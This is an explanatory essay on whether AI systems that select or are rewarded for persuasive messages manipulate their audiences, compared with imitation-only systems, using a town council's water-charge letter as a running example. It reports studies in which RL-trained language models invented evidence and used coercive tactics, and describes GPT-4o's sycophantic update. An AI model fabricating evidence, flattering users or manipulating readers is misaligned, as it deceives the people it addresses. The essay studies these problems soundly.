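# Imitating human arguers and the manipulation objection to optimized persuasion

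## The objection to optimized persuasion and the proposal to imitate instead

Optimized persuasion means producing messages by a process that favours those that most change what an audience believes or chooses. Advertisers and election campaigns have long done a slow version of this by testing slogans. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, make it easy to do with hundreds of drafts at a time. Critics often call the result manipulative, even when every sentence in the winning message is true. By manipulation they mean influencing beliefs or choices by wrongful means, whatever the goal. One proposed remedy is to build an AI system that only imitates how human arguers write and is never rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

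Suppose a town council wants to introduce a water charge and can use either of two AI systems to write a letter that will win residents' support. One, a letter-picking system, writes several hundred letters, uses a model to predict how far each would shift residents' opinions, and sends the one with the largest predicted shift. The other, an imitator, is trained only to produce the text that human arguers would probably produce in the same situation. It writes one letter, much as a competent human campaigner would with the same facts.

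### The objection in steps

The manipulation objection applies to the letter-picking system, and it runs as follows.

1. In optimized persuasion, a message goes out because it will probably change more minds than the other candidates.
2. Whoever picks a message on that ground picks it for its effect and not for the reasons it gives. Good reasons help a message only so far as they raise its score, and anything else that raises the score helps just as much.
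3. To influence people with messages picked for their effect, and not for the reasons they give, is to manipulate them.

Conclusion: optimized persuasion is manipulative, whatever its messages happen to say.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 3 is the moral premise, and philosophers who disagree about what makes influence manipulative will disagree about it too. A defender of optimized persuasion has a decent reply to premise 2, though it looks safe. If only good reasons moved the residents, then scoring letters by how much they shift opinions would in practice mean scoring them by how good their reasons are, and the letter-picking system would send the best-argued letter it had. So premise 2 depends partly on the empirical question of what audiences respond to.

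None of the three premises requires the persuader to say anything false. Suppose the winning letter opens with the burst main that flooded Mill Lane in January, but leaves out that the charge would pay for a treatment works across town and would not replace that main. A fact-checker would pass the letter, because the flood happened. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review that covers persuasion by AI, uses selective presentation of facts to illustrate why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

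Conversely, a human campaigner who misreads the engineer's report and prints the wrong repair cost has told residents something false without manipulating anyone. Checking the facts in the letter-picking system's output is therefore worth doing, but it would not answer the objection, which is about how the system chose the letter. The two systems could produce identical letters, and the objection would still apply only to the letter-picking system. Whether that result is sensible or absurd again depends on the account of manipulation.

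### How such systems learn to write

Both of the council's systems would start from a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. The program gives a probability to every possible next word at each point in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts it to raise the probabilities of the words that did come next. To write, the model draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

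Supervised fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The council's contractor might collect a few thousand letters that campaigners wrote about local charges and adjust the model until it is more likely to write letters like those. The demonstrator is the person or system whose texts the model copies.

A reward model is a separate model that takes a text and returns a score. For the water charge, the score would be a predicted shift in opinion. The contractor could train the model on earlier letters and records of how readers' survey answers changed after they read them.

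Reinforcement learning uses such a score as a reward to train the model that writes the letters. Training makes high-scoring letters more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so after enough rounds the model writes, on its first attempt, the kind of letter that used to score highest.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the writer. It draws n drafts, scores them and sends the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means stronger selection. The council's letter-picking system works this way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a real use of the method. The researchers fitted a reward model to 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict changes in belief. In live political conversations with adults in the UK, a language model then drafted 12 candidate replies at each turn in one study and 20 in another, and the participant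 saw only the reply that the reward model scored highest.

The difference between copying and rewarding is easiest to see in what each kind of training tries to make large. Write $\pi(x \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives to letter $x$ in situation $s$. Supervised fine-tuning on human letters $x_1, \dots, x_N$, written in situations $s_1, \dots, s_N$, raises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(x_i \mid s_i),$$

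while reinforcement learning raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s,x)\,],$$

the average reward $r$ of the letters that the model itself writes. If $r$ measures the shift in residents' opinions, the residents' reactions are the whole content of the second formula. The first contains no term for them at all. They can get in only indirectly, through whatever led the human authors to write as they did and whatever led the contractor to choose those letters.

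### What a reward for belief change brings with it

The reply to premise 2 was that an audience might respond only to good reasons. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, offer recent evidence against relying on that. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor, using a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three messages. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

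The smaller of the two main prosecutor models was trained by reinforcement learning against a sceptical juror, who began at a probability of 0.1. After 100 steps, the model moved that probability by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 before training. The models also went from inventing about one evidentiary claim per game before training to more than six afterwards. The fabrication carried over to two settings outside the training, in which a model was selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice.

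In a further analysis that bears directly on premise 2, Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' tactics into 42 strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable. They then measured which strategies were associated with larger shifts in belief, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and what they call belief coercion were among the strategies with the strongest associations, as were some acceptable ones, including plain logical appeal. The reward did not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable strategies, so training could strengthen whichever were easier to find.

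For this audience, the amount an argument changed beliefs was clearly not a measure of how good its reasons were. It is less certain how far this applies to people. The juror was a language model, and human residents might be harder or easier to fool with invented evidence. The same model also did the auditing that labelled tactics as unacceptable, and some of its labels were rather strict. For example, it counted the phrase "I urge you to update your belief" as coercive.

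The objection would hold even if the models had fabricated nothing. A letter with every invention removed would still have reached residents because it scored best, so premises 1 to 3 would still apply to it. Inventing evidence is a separate problem, which nearly everyone would consider wrong and for which a council could add a penalty. In some cases the models could not recognise their own inventions as unsupported when questioned outside the conversation, so the problem there was partly error rather than deceit.

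### The proposal and the two replies

The proposal to imitate removes the reward. The system is trained on what human arguers wrote, by next-word prediction and supervised fine-tuning, with no measure of opinion change anywhere in the process, and what it writes is sent. Its letter about the water charge would be sent because it is the sort of letter a campaigner would write. Nobody would have chosen it, by judgment or by score, for persuading more residents than the alternatives. If that is right, premise 1 is false of the imitator, and the objection does not apply to it even if premises 2 and 3 are true.

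Imitation learning is a standard training method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, describes it as a setting in which the learner sees no rewards and has only a collection of an expert's behaviour to copy. Engineers typically use it where a good reward is hard to define, as in driving or conversation. Persuasion is an unusual case because a reward is easy to define by asking people their opinion before and after, and the designer would deliberately choose not to use it.

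The hope that copying people could make AI safe also predates this use of the idea. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital post from AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". But Christiano thought the idea seriously flawed, because a machine that cannot match a person exactly may copy the wrong aspects of their behavior.

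In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while a robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock the pile over just as a person does. On several natural measures of resemblance, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time, because the person never succeeds slowly. An imitator of campaigners could plausibly go wrong in a similar way. If it could reproduce the slogans perfectly but could not follow the council's accounts as a good campaigner would, it might rely on the slogans in its letters. Christiano's fallback was to return to maximization, for instance by having a rater score how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. This would optimize for resemblance, and it need not measure what residents come to believe.

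Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more confidently in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, though they discuss human extinction rather than persuasion. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. This argument depends on people not already behaving in the feared way, but people do manipulate each other. A campaigner who writes that any decent neighbour will back the charge is using an ordinary form of manipulation, and a system that wrote the same sentence would be imitating well.

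The first reply to the proposal, the reply from copied habits, is that human argument contains manipulative moves, and an imitator that learns from it will reproduce them. Carroll and colleagues list imitation of human data as one way AI systems can come to manipulate without anyone intending it, along with optimization on human feedback such as approval or clicks. They add that manipulative material is hard to filter out because it can be subtle. How much this matters for the council depends on the base rate, meaning the share of the imitator's drafts that are manipulative before anyone selects among them.

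The other reply grants that the imitator's training doesn't optimize for persuasion, but argues that optimization can enter afterwards. A council officer with an imitator will probably ask it for twenty letters and send the one that looks most likely to work, which is best-of-n sampling with the officer as the reward model. Or the contractor might fine-tune the imitator on the drafts that scored best, which is called rejection fine-tuning.

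A model trained only to imitate can still learn habits that were selected for their effect on people. Besides using a reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier study, so that a model would copy conversational approaches that had worked. The fine-tuning was pure copying, but the dialogues were chosen because they had persuaded people.

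### Chat assistants are not imitation-only persuaders

The imitation-only persuader is a proposed design that today's chat assistants do not follow, because their training also rewards answers that win approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, applies supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning with a mixture of reward signals. Those signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

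The same post describes how this went wrong in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

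OpenAI is not unusual in this. The newsletter Interconnects, discussing the same episode, called reinforcement learning from human feedback and related preference tuning central to current models. The approval can also come from an AI system. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a reinforcement learning phase in which an AI system gave feedback in place of humans, based on written principles.

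A reward for approval is still different from a reward for persuasion. When a council officer asks a chat assistant for the water-charge letter, the assistant has been shaped by the approval of people who request text, as the officer does, and not by the residents who will read the letter. So the assistant is neither of the council's two systems. A pushy letter from it would be weak evidence against the imitation proposal, because the rewards might have caused the pushiness, and a fair-minded letter would be equally weak evidence for the proposal.

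## What makes influence manipulative, and whether the origin of a message matters

The truth of premise 3, that picking messages for their effect is manipulation, depends on what manipulation is. Most philosophers who try to define it start by contrasting it with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and lets them decide, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey revised in 2026, lists everyday tactics that a theory of manipulation should handle, including exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours).

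The survey separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. The objection needs an answer to both, because in it, "manipulation" means influence that is wrong in the way it works. Some philosophers use the word neutrally, so their definitions support premise 3 only when combined with an argument that the influence is wrong. Usage also varies by field. In law, the word can cover inducing someone to trade a stock at an artificially inflated price (Krook 2025, *Manipulation and the AI Act*).

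### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an especially influential account, on which "manipulation is hidden influence". They count an influence as hidden if people are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that this definition requires success, since a would-be manipulator whose target notices the influence has only attempted manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation similarly but more loosely, as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding".

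The account explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives, since nobody can weigh or resist an influence they can't see. Its main difficulty is that some manipulation is open. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. Janice can see what he is doing, but she cancels the trip anyway.

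Klenk also objects that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes the nature of an act depend on how its target reacts. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. Under this definition, the salesman has not manipulated anyone, although he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert buyer. The definition also suggests that buyers who could have spotted the trick are partly at fault for being manipulated. Defenders could require only *attempted* hidden influence, which would address the salesman's case but not Mike's.

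Applying the account to the council's letter about the water charge requires deciding what must be hidden. Residents know that the council wants their support, but they probably don't know that a program scored several hundred drafts. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how it was trained, or even that it is operating, and they leave open which kind of ignorance matters. If the scoring has to be visible, the letter-picking system manipulates residents until the council adds a note explaining how it chose the letter. But an undisclosed imitator would be hidden in the same way, and a similar note would fix it.

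### Bypassing or undermining reason

Other accounts identify manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a definition intended to be measurable, describing manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating the target's capacity to reason.

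The view that manipulation circumvents reason depends on how literally one takes "circumventing". If the influence must avoid deliberation altogether, only things like hypnosis and an exaggerated version of subliminal advertising qualify, and guilt trips and peer pressure do not. If any non-rational influence counts, then so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, according to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One could widen "reason" to include appropriate emotions, but then one would have to distinguish appropriate appeals to emotion from manipulative ones, which is close to the original problem.

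In a better version of this view, the target still reasons, but badly. Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who has decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment that she badly wants. The doctor could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment. Instead the doctor says, also truthfully, that 10 per cent do not, and this framing leads her to turn it down, even though she has thought about her decision.

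A council letter could exploit the same effect by choosing between "nine in ten households can afford this" and "one in ten cannot". Either phrase would affect a reader the same way whether a program had scored it against others or a campaigner had simply written it.

### Trickery

Robert Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation covers more than causing false beliefs. He defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms", meaning the ideals that such states should meet. A belief violates the norms if it is false, and an emotion does if it does not suit the situation. Attention does if someone focuses on something that matters less to the choice at hand.

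The norm for attention is useful for judging letters that contain no factual errors. The letter that opens with the flood on Mill Lane, for example, directs residents' attention to something that has little to do with their decision. Claudia Mills gives a related definition, in which a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones or faulty arguments as sound ones.

Philosophers who accept some form of trickery account disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief or reason is faulty. Mills, and Noggle in 1996, use the influencer's own standards, so a council officer who sincerely thinks the Mill Lane flood is relevant tricks nobody. Jason Hanna asks whether the belief or reason really is faulty, so the officer's sincerity is no defence. The influencer's standards are awkward to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether the model has any view of what residents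 ought to believe.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account but credits it with avoiding the counterexamples that damaged accounts based on hidden influence and bypassed reason. The trickery account has more difficulty explaining open pressure, such as a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone, because nobody is being tricked. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to cover such cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. In the example, the parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But the parent may not be making a mistake, since they may sensibly decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone.

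### Pressure

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of manipulation as pressure. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but finds it awkward to resist and agrees for the sake of their relationship. The doctor has gone beyond persuasion but has not coerced the patient, because refusing was not unreasonably hard.

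Most philosophers in this group claim only that such pressure is enough to make influence manipulative, and allow that there are other kinds of manipulation. Some therefore use an either-or definition. Joel Rudinow, for instance, defined manipulation in 1978 as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Definitions like this cover far more of the everyday list than definitions based on trickery or pressure alone, but they don't explain why both count as manipulation.

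If the council's letter tells residents that any decent neighbour will back the charge, it puts social pressure on them not to disagree. Residents face that pressure whoever wrote the sentence and whatever led the council to send it.

### Recklessness about means and the indifference view

Marcia Baron turned attention from the target to the manipulator. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to steer other people. The opposite vice is holding back when one should step in, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. In 2014 she described the manipulator's state of mind as "a combination of intent and recklessness". Manipulators intend to get someone to do what they want, and are reckless about how they do it. They need not mean to mislead anyone, and may not realise that they are being manipulative.

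The vice is too broad to define manipulation by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked them to stop is overdoing it, but isn't manipulating.

Klenk gives a more exact definition, now known as the indifference view. A person M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
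- M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns the method, so M can meet it while caring a great deal about whether S has reasons. A parent who gets a child to brush her teeth by promising a sticker knows there are excellent reasons to brush. The parent still meets both conditions, having picked the sticker because it works and not because it shows the child any of those reasons. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible, because he doesn't treat "manipulation" as in itself a term of criticism.

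Klenk first called this careless influence, but the name suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, therefore defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the influencer's choice of means. A rough test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same means even if they revealed no reasons.

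The letter-picking system clearly fails this test because it would send its top-scoring letter whether or not the letter gave residents a reason to support the charge. The indifference view comes closest of all these definitions to premise 3. But because Klenk uses the word "manipulation" neutrally, a critic of the council would still have to show that this kind of indifference is wrong.

### Manipulation that nobody intends

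The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm much like the council's, which tries variations in content and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. It could easily settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and installs the more effective one. A designer who wanted only a good website can end up with one that exploits its users.

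One could hold that manipulation requires intent and deny that the software manipulates, or one could drop the intent requirement. According to the encyclopedia, many people are likely to dislike both options. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson look for alternatives in their chapter "Manipulative machines". According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, one alternative is that people might use the concept as if machines could manipulate, even if machines don't literally do so. The chapter also considers starting from the purpose that the concept serves.

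Klenk's account of manipulation replaces intention with function. A subscription page that makes cancelling very difficult has the function of locking customers in, and this function explains the design even if nobody meant to trap anyone. YouTube's "watch next" feature likewise has a goal, and the aim of giving viewers reasons to watch a video doesn't explain why the feature offers it. On this view, the letter-picking system manipulates residents even if everyone at the council means well. An imitator has a different function, which is to produce what a campaigner would write, but that is not the same as revealing reasons either.

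Appealing to a system's function does not remove all the difficulty about intentions. The contractor might say the letter-picking system's function is to raise a score, while the council might say it is to explain the charge effectively. Deciding between these descriptions requires checking which letter the system would select when the most effective letter is not the one that explains the charge best. Under the rule described here, it would select the letter with the highest score.

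### Four axes for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues set out four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI can vary, and consider how one might measure each. They do not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward or reduces its loss (the error that training tries to make small). In one formal test, a system has an incentive to control people's opinions if a diagram of causes and effects contains a path from its actions, through those opinions, to whatever it is trained to maximise. By this test, a system rewarded for changing residents' minds has the incentive, but one trained only to match human letters does not. The second system may still reduce its loss by writing a manipulative sentence if a human wrote one like it. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn against judging incentives by the objective alone, since the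 problem can come from the training data.

By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They do not mean this as a claim about machine minds or as an excuse for designers.

**Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

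One definition of harm compares how well off people are with how well off they would have been without the system's action. Applying it requires judging what would have happened otherwise and which changes are bad. Residents who come to support the water charge may be better or worse off for it, depending on whether the treatment works are worth the money, which is what the town is arguing about.

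The case for requiring intent is that a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. Suppose a system tries actions more or less at random while it learns, and one happens to be covert, harmful and rewarded. It seems wrong to call this single accident manipulation when the system does not act this way consistently. Requiring intent would limit the definition to systems that reliably act on their incentives.

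However, a definition of manipulation that depends on intent gives designers little guidance, because researchers do not agree on how to measure intent in an AI system or how much would be enough. Under one proposal that Carroll and colleagues review, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and the action was at least as good as any alternative according to the system's own goals and model of the world. In language models, both the goals and the world model are usually hard to inspect. The letter-picking system is an unusually simple case, since the rejected letters and their scores could all be recorded.

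Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Janice's case is a problem for this argument. She knew what her father was doing, but it was not coercion by the definition that Carroll and colleagues cite. That definition requires limiting someone to a single acceptable choice, and she could still have gone to New York.

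Their discussion of incentives raises a more basic question of whether to define manipulation by how a system affects people or by where the effect comes from. A definition based on effects would give little weight to incentives. A system with randomly set parameters could in principle, with extremely low probability, produce the most manipulative text imaginable without any incentive to do so. Someone who cares about effects would object to that text as much as to the same text from a system with an incentive to manipulate.

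### Two identical letters

To isolate the origin of a message, suppose the letter-picking system and the imitator happen to produce the same letter, word for word. The council sends one system's letter to half the town and the other's to the other half, on the same letterhead, without telling anyone how either letter was produced.

If the letter misleads people about Mill Lane or shames those who disagree, it does so in both halves of the town. Any framing effect is equally strong in both groups, apart from ordinary differences between readers. Either both letters are therefore manipulative or neither is, under accounts based on bypassed reason, trickery or pressure. The same is true under the hidden influence account, because the council has disclosed neither process.

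Some of these accounts mention the sender's state of mind. Mills's manipulator, for example, knows that the reasons are bad. But this is knowledge about the letter, not about why it was chosen over other drafts. An officer who realises that the Mill Lane opening is misleading and sends it anyway is equally guilty whether the letter was produced by imitation or by selection.

Only Baron's and Klenk's accounts allow different verdicts on the two letters. On Klenk's view, the selected letter is manipulative because the council sent it for its predicted effect. The council sent the imitated letter for a different reason, which has to be assessed separately. Baron would ask whether the people responsible were reckless about how they influenced others, and a council that sends whatever scores highest looks more reckless than one that asks for an ordinary letter and reads it carefully.

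### Gorin's politician

The identical letters could both be bad. Gorin thinks someone can manipulate people with good arguments alone. His main example is Candidate Green, who runs for president solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win on that issue. Polling experts tell her what voters care about, and she adopts the most popular positions on everything else, whether or not she agrees with them. She argues for them persuasively, wins, and begins to carry out climate policies that most of her voters oppose.

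Gorin adds that the popular policies were the right ones, so voters who chose Green for her platform had good reasons and acted on them. Nothing bypassed or impaired their reasoning. He still finds it plausible that Green manipulated them, because she based her platform strictly on what was popular.

Gorin also uses the case against Mills, who defines manipulators as people who pass off bad reasons as good. Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and judges them by whether they work. Gorin replies that good reasons sometimes work best, so a manipulator who cares only about what works will sometimes use good reasons, and will then not fit Mills's definition.

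The Green example is inconclusive, however. She conceals how little the popular policies matter to her and how much the unpopular ones do, so a defender of the hidden influence or trickery account can say that she manipulates voters by giving them a false picture of her priorities. Gorin's other example, which has a similar complication, involves someone who gives sound advice for two months to build trust for a planned lie but has to leave the country before telling it.

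Klenk describes a simpler version, in which a politician gives rational arguments only because they are the most promising way to win. Even if she has no secret programme and will do everything she promises, Klenk counts her as manipulative, because she would switch to bad arguments if they worked better. Without concealment, the charge is less obviously right. Many people would probably call her cynical but think she had treated her voters well enough.

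The simpler politician's case matters for the council because her voters respond only to good reasons, like the audience supposed in the reply to premise 2. If she still manipulates them, the letter-picking system could be manipulative even with a perfectly rational audience. If she does not, the objection depends much more on how real audiences respond, and Wei and colleagues' results with a simulated juror become more important.

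### What each account examines

The accounts differ in what someone would have to inspect to apply them.

| Account | What it examines | Can the identical letters get different verdicts? | Does Gorin's Candidate Green manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reasons in disguise (Mills) | Content: the quality of the reasons | No | No, since her arguments are good |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Content: the price put on refusing | No | No |
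| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Effect on the reader: what goes unnoticed | No, if neither process is disclosed | Only if hiding her priorities counts |
| Bypassed or undermined reason (Raz, Renzo) | Effect on the reader: how well he or she reasons | No | No, on Gorin's description |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Effect on the reader: faulty beliefs, attention or emotions | No | Only if a false picture of her priorities counts |
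| Recklessness (Baron) | Process of choice: the influencer's care about means | Yes | Probably |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Process of choice: what explains the means | Yes | Yes |

The imitation proposal changes how a letter is produced. If manipulation depends only on content, two letters with the same words are either both manipulative or both not. The same is true if it depends only on the effect on readers, provided the letters go to similar readers in similar circumstances. So replacing selection with imitation can make the same letter non-manipulative only if manipulation depends at least partly on how its words were chosen.

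On the other accounts, imitation might still reduce the number of manipulative letters sent, because an imitator could write fewer misleading letters than a system that searches for whatever moves people. Showing this would require counting misleading letters. A council could also get the same benefit without imitation, by keeping the letter-picking system and having a strict editor reject the misleading drafts.

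### Does the process wrong anyone?

If only accounts of the process can help the proposal, it depends on whether those accounts are sound. Their most serious difficulty is that they seem to imply a wrong without a victim. Two neighbours might receive identical letters, both true and fair, one from each system. They would have the same information, reasons and freedom to disagree. If the first complained of manipulation, the council could point out that her neighbour got the same letter and ask what she had lost.

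Sophie Gibert argues that the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights", which makes the difficulty greater. A letter might infringe a right if it lied or used private data that the council was not entitled to use. It is harder to name a right that a true and fair letter infringes merely because it was the most persuasive of several hundred.

A related complaint is that Klenk's view makes a great many economic interactions manipulative, because sellers do not aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. Klenk answers that manipulative influence need not be wrong. This may save his definition, but it doesn't help the manipulation objection, which depends on the influence being wrong.

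A better reply starts from what the neighbours were relying on. Suppose a doctor always prescribes whichever drug pays the highest commission, and one day this happens to be the drug an honest doctor would have prescribed. The patient's treatment is no worse, but she can fairly complain because she relied on the doctor to choose with her health in mind. This fits Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people.

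Residents are in a similar position. Few will read the engineer's report on the waterworks, so they rely on the council to pick out the points that bear on the charge. If the council instead picks the points that move them most, it fails them even when the resulting letter is fair, because it would have sent a misleading letter if that had scored higher. That seems reason enough to object to the process, at least where an audience is entitled to expect this kind of care. The reply is weaker for a soap advertisement or a barrister's closing speech, where nobody expects a neutral choice of points.

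The reply also sets a standard for whatever replaces the letter-picking system. A doctor who prescribed what other doctors usually prescribe would take no commission, but would not be choosing with the patient's health in mind either.

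## Whether an imitator chooses its words for their effect

An imitator is like the doctor who prescribes whatever other doctors usually prescribe. Its defenders can admit that nobody chose its words with residents' interests in mind and still argue, from two premises, that the manipulation objection does not apply to it.

A. The manipulation objection applies to a message only if a person or a process chose it because it would probably change minds.

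B. An imitator produces its message because human arguers would probably write it in that situation, and not because it would probably change minds.

Conclusion: the manipulation objection does not apply to an imitator's message.

Premise A comes from the wording of the objection. Even if the conclusion is true, an imitator's letter could still mislead residents, and the council would still be to blame for sending it.

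Premise B is a factual claim about the system. Defenders can support it with the training formula and a thought experiment about what would make the letters change.

### The training formula has no term for readers

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid s_i)$ over the human letters $x_i$ and their situations $s_i$. That sum has no term for residents' reactions. Even if the council had surveyed the people who received each letter and recorded their average shift in opinion, $y_i$, the contractor could delete those figures, or shuffle them among the letters, without changing the trained model.

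Training moves $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the objective. For a human letter $x_i$, the imitator's step is in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid s_i),$$

while reinforcement learning takes an average over letters that the model itself writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,r(s,x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\,\right].$$

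Apart from where the letters come from, the only difference is the reward $r(s,x)$, which multiplies each step. If the reward measures opinion change, a letter that changes residents' opinions a lot makes the model much more likely to write similar letters. Imitation gives every human letter the same weight, so one that persuaded nobody counts as much as one that persuaded a whole town.

A second formula gives the end point of this training. Let $p(x \mid s)$ be the probability that a human arguer writes letter $x$ in situation $s$. Averaged over human letters, the imitator's loss is

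$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable human letters are, which training cannot change. The second measures the mismatch between the imitator and the humans, and it is zero only when the imitator is as likely as the humans to write any given letter. If 30 per cent of campaigners would open with the flood on Mill Lane, a perfect imitator opens with it in 30 per cent of its drafts, however persuasive that opening is.

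### Changing what persuades people

The thought experiment is a counterfactual test in which we keep the human texts fixed, change what persuades readers, retrain both systems, and see which system's letters change.

Suppose the flood opening shifts opinion by six points on average, and a plain account of the treatment works shifts it by two. The letter-picking system sends a letter about the flood. Now suppose residents had grown tired of hearing about Mill Lane, so the flood opening shifted opinion by only one point. Once its reward model has learned this, the letter-picking system sends the plain account. The imitator trains on the same campaigners' letters and still opens with the flood 30 per cent of the time.

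*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same idea to separate agents from other things. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper calls this kind of adaptation a "test for goal-directed influence". By that test, an imitator's persuasive letter is like the rock, because it may work extremely well on residents but the imitator did not fit it to them.

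Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what the tester allows to adapt. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't change its behavior, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They treat a model trained by reinforcement learning the same way. It stops adapting when training stops, so it is an agent only when considered together with its training process.

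In the council's case, a model trained to persuade by reinforcement learning would keep writing the same letters after residents had changed, so a tester who ignored its training would wrongly conclude that it doesn't choose its words for their effect. The test therefore has to include training. But a critic can then ask why it should leave out the human writers the imitator learned from. If floods had always bored people, campaigners would have noticed and written about them less, and the imitator would have copied that too.

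| What adapts after residents change | Letter-picking system | Model trained by reinforcement learning on opinion change | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same letters | Same letters | Same letters |
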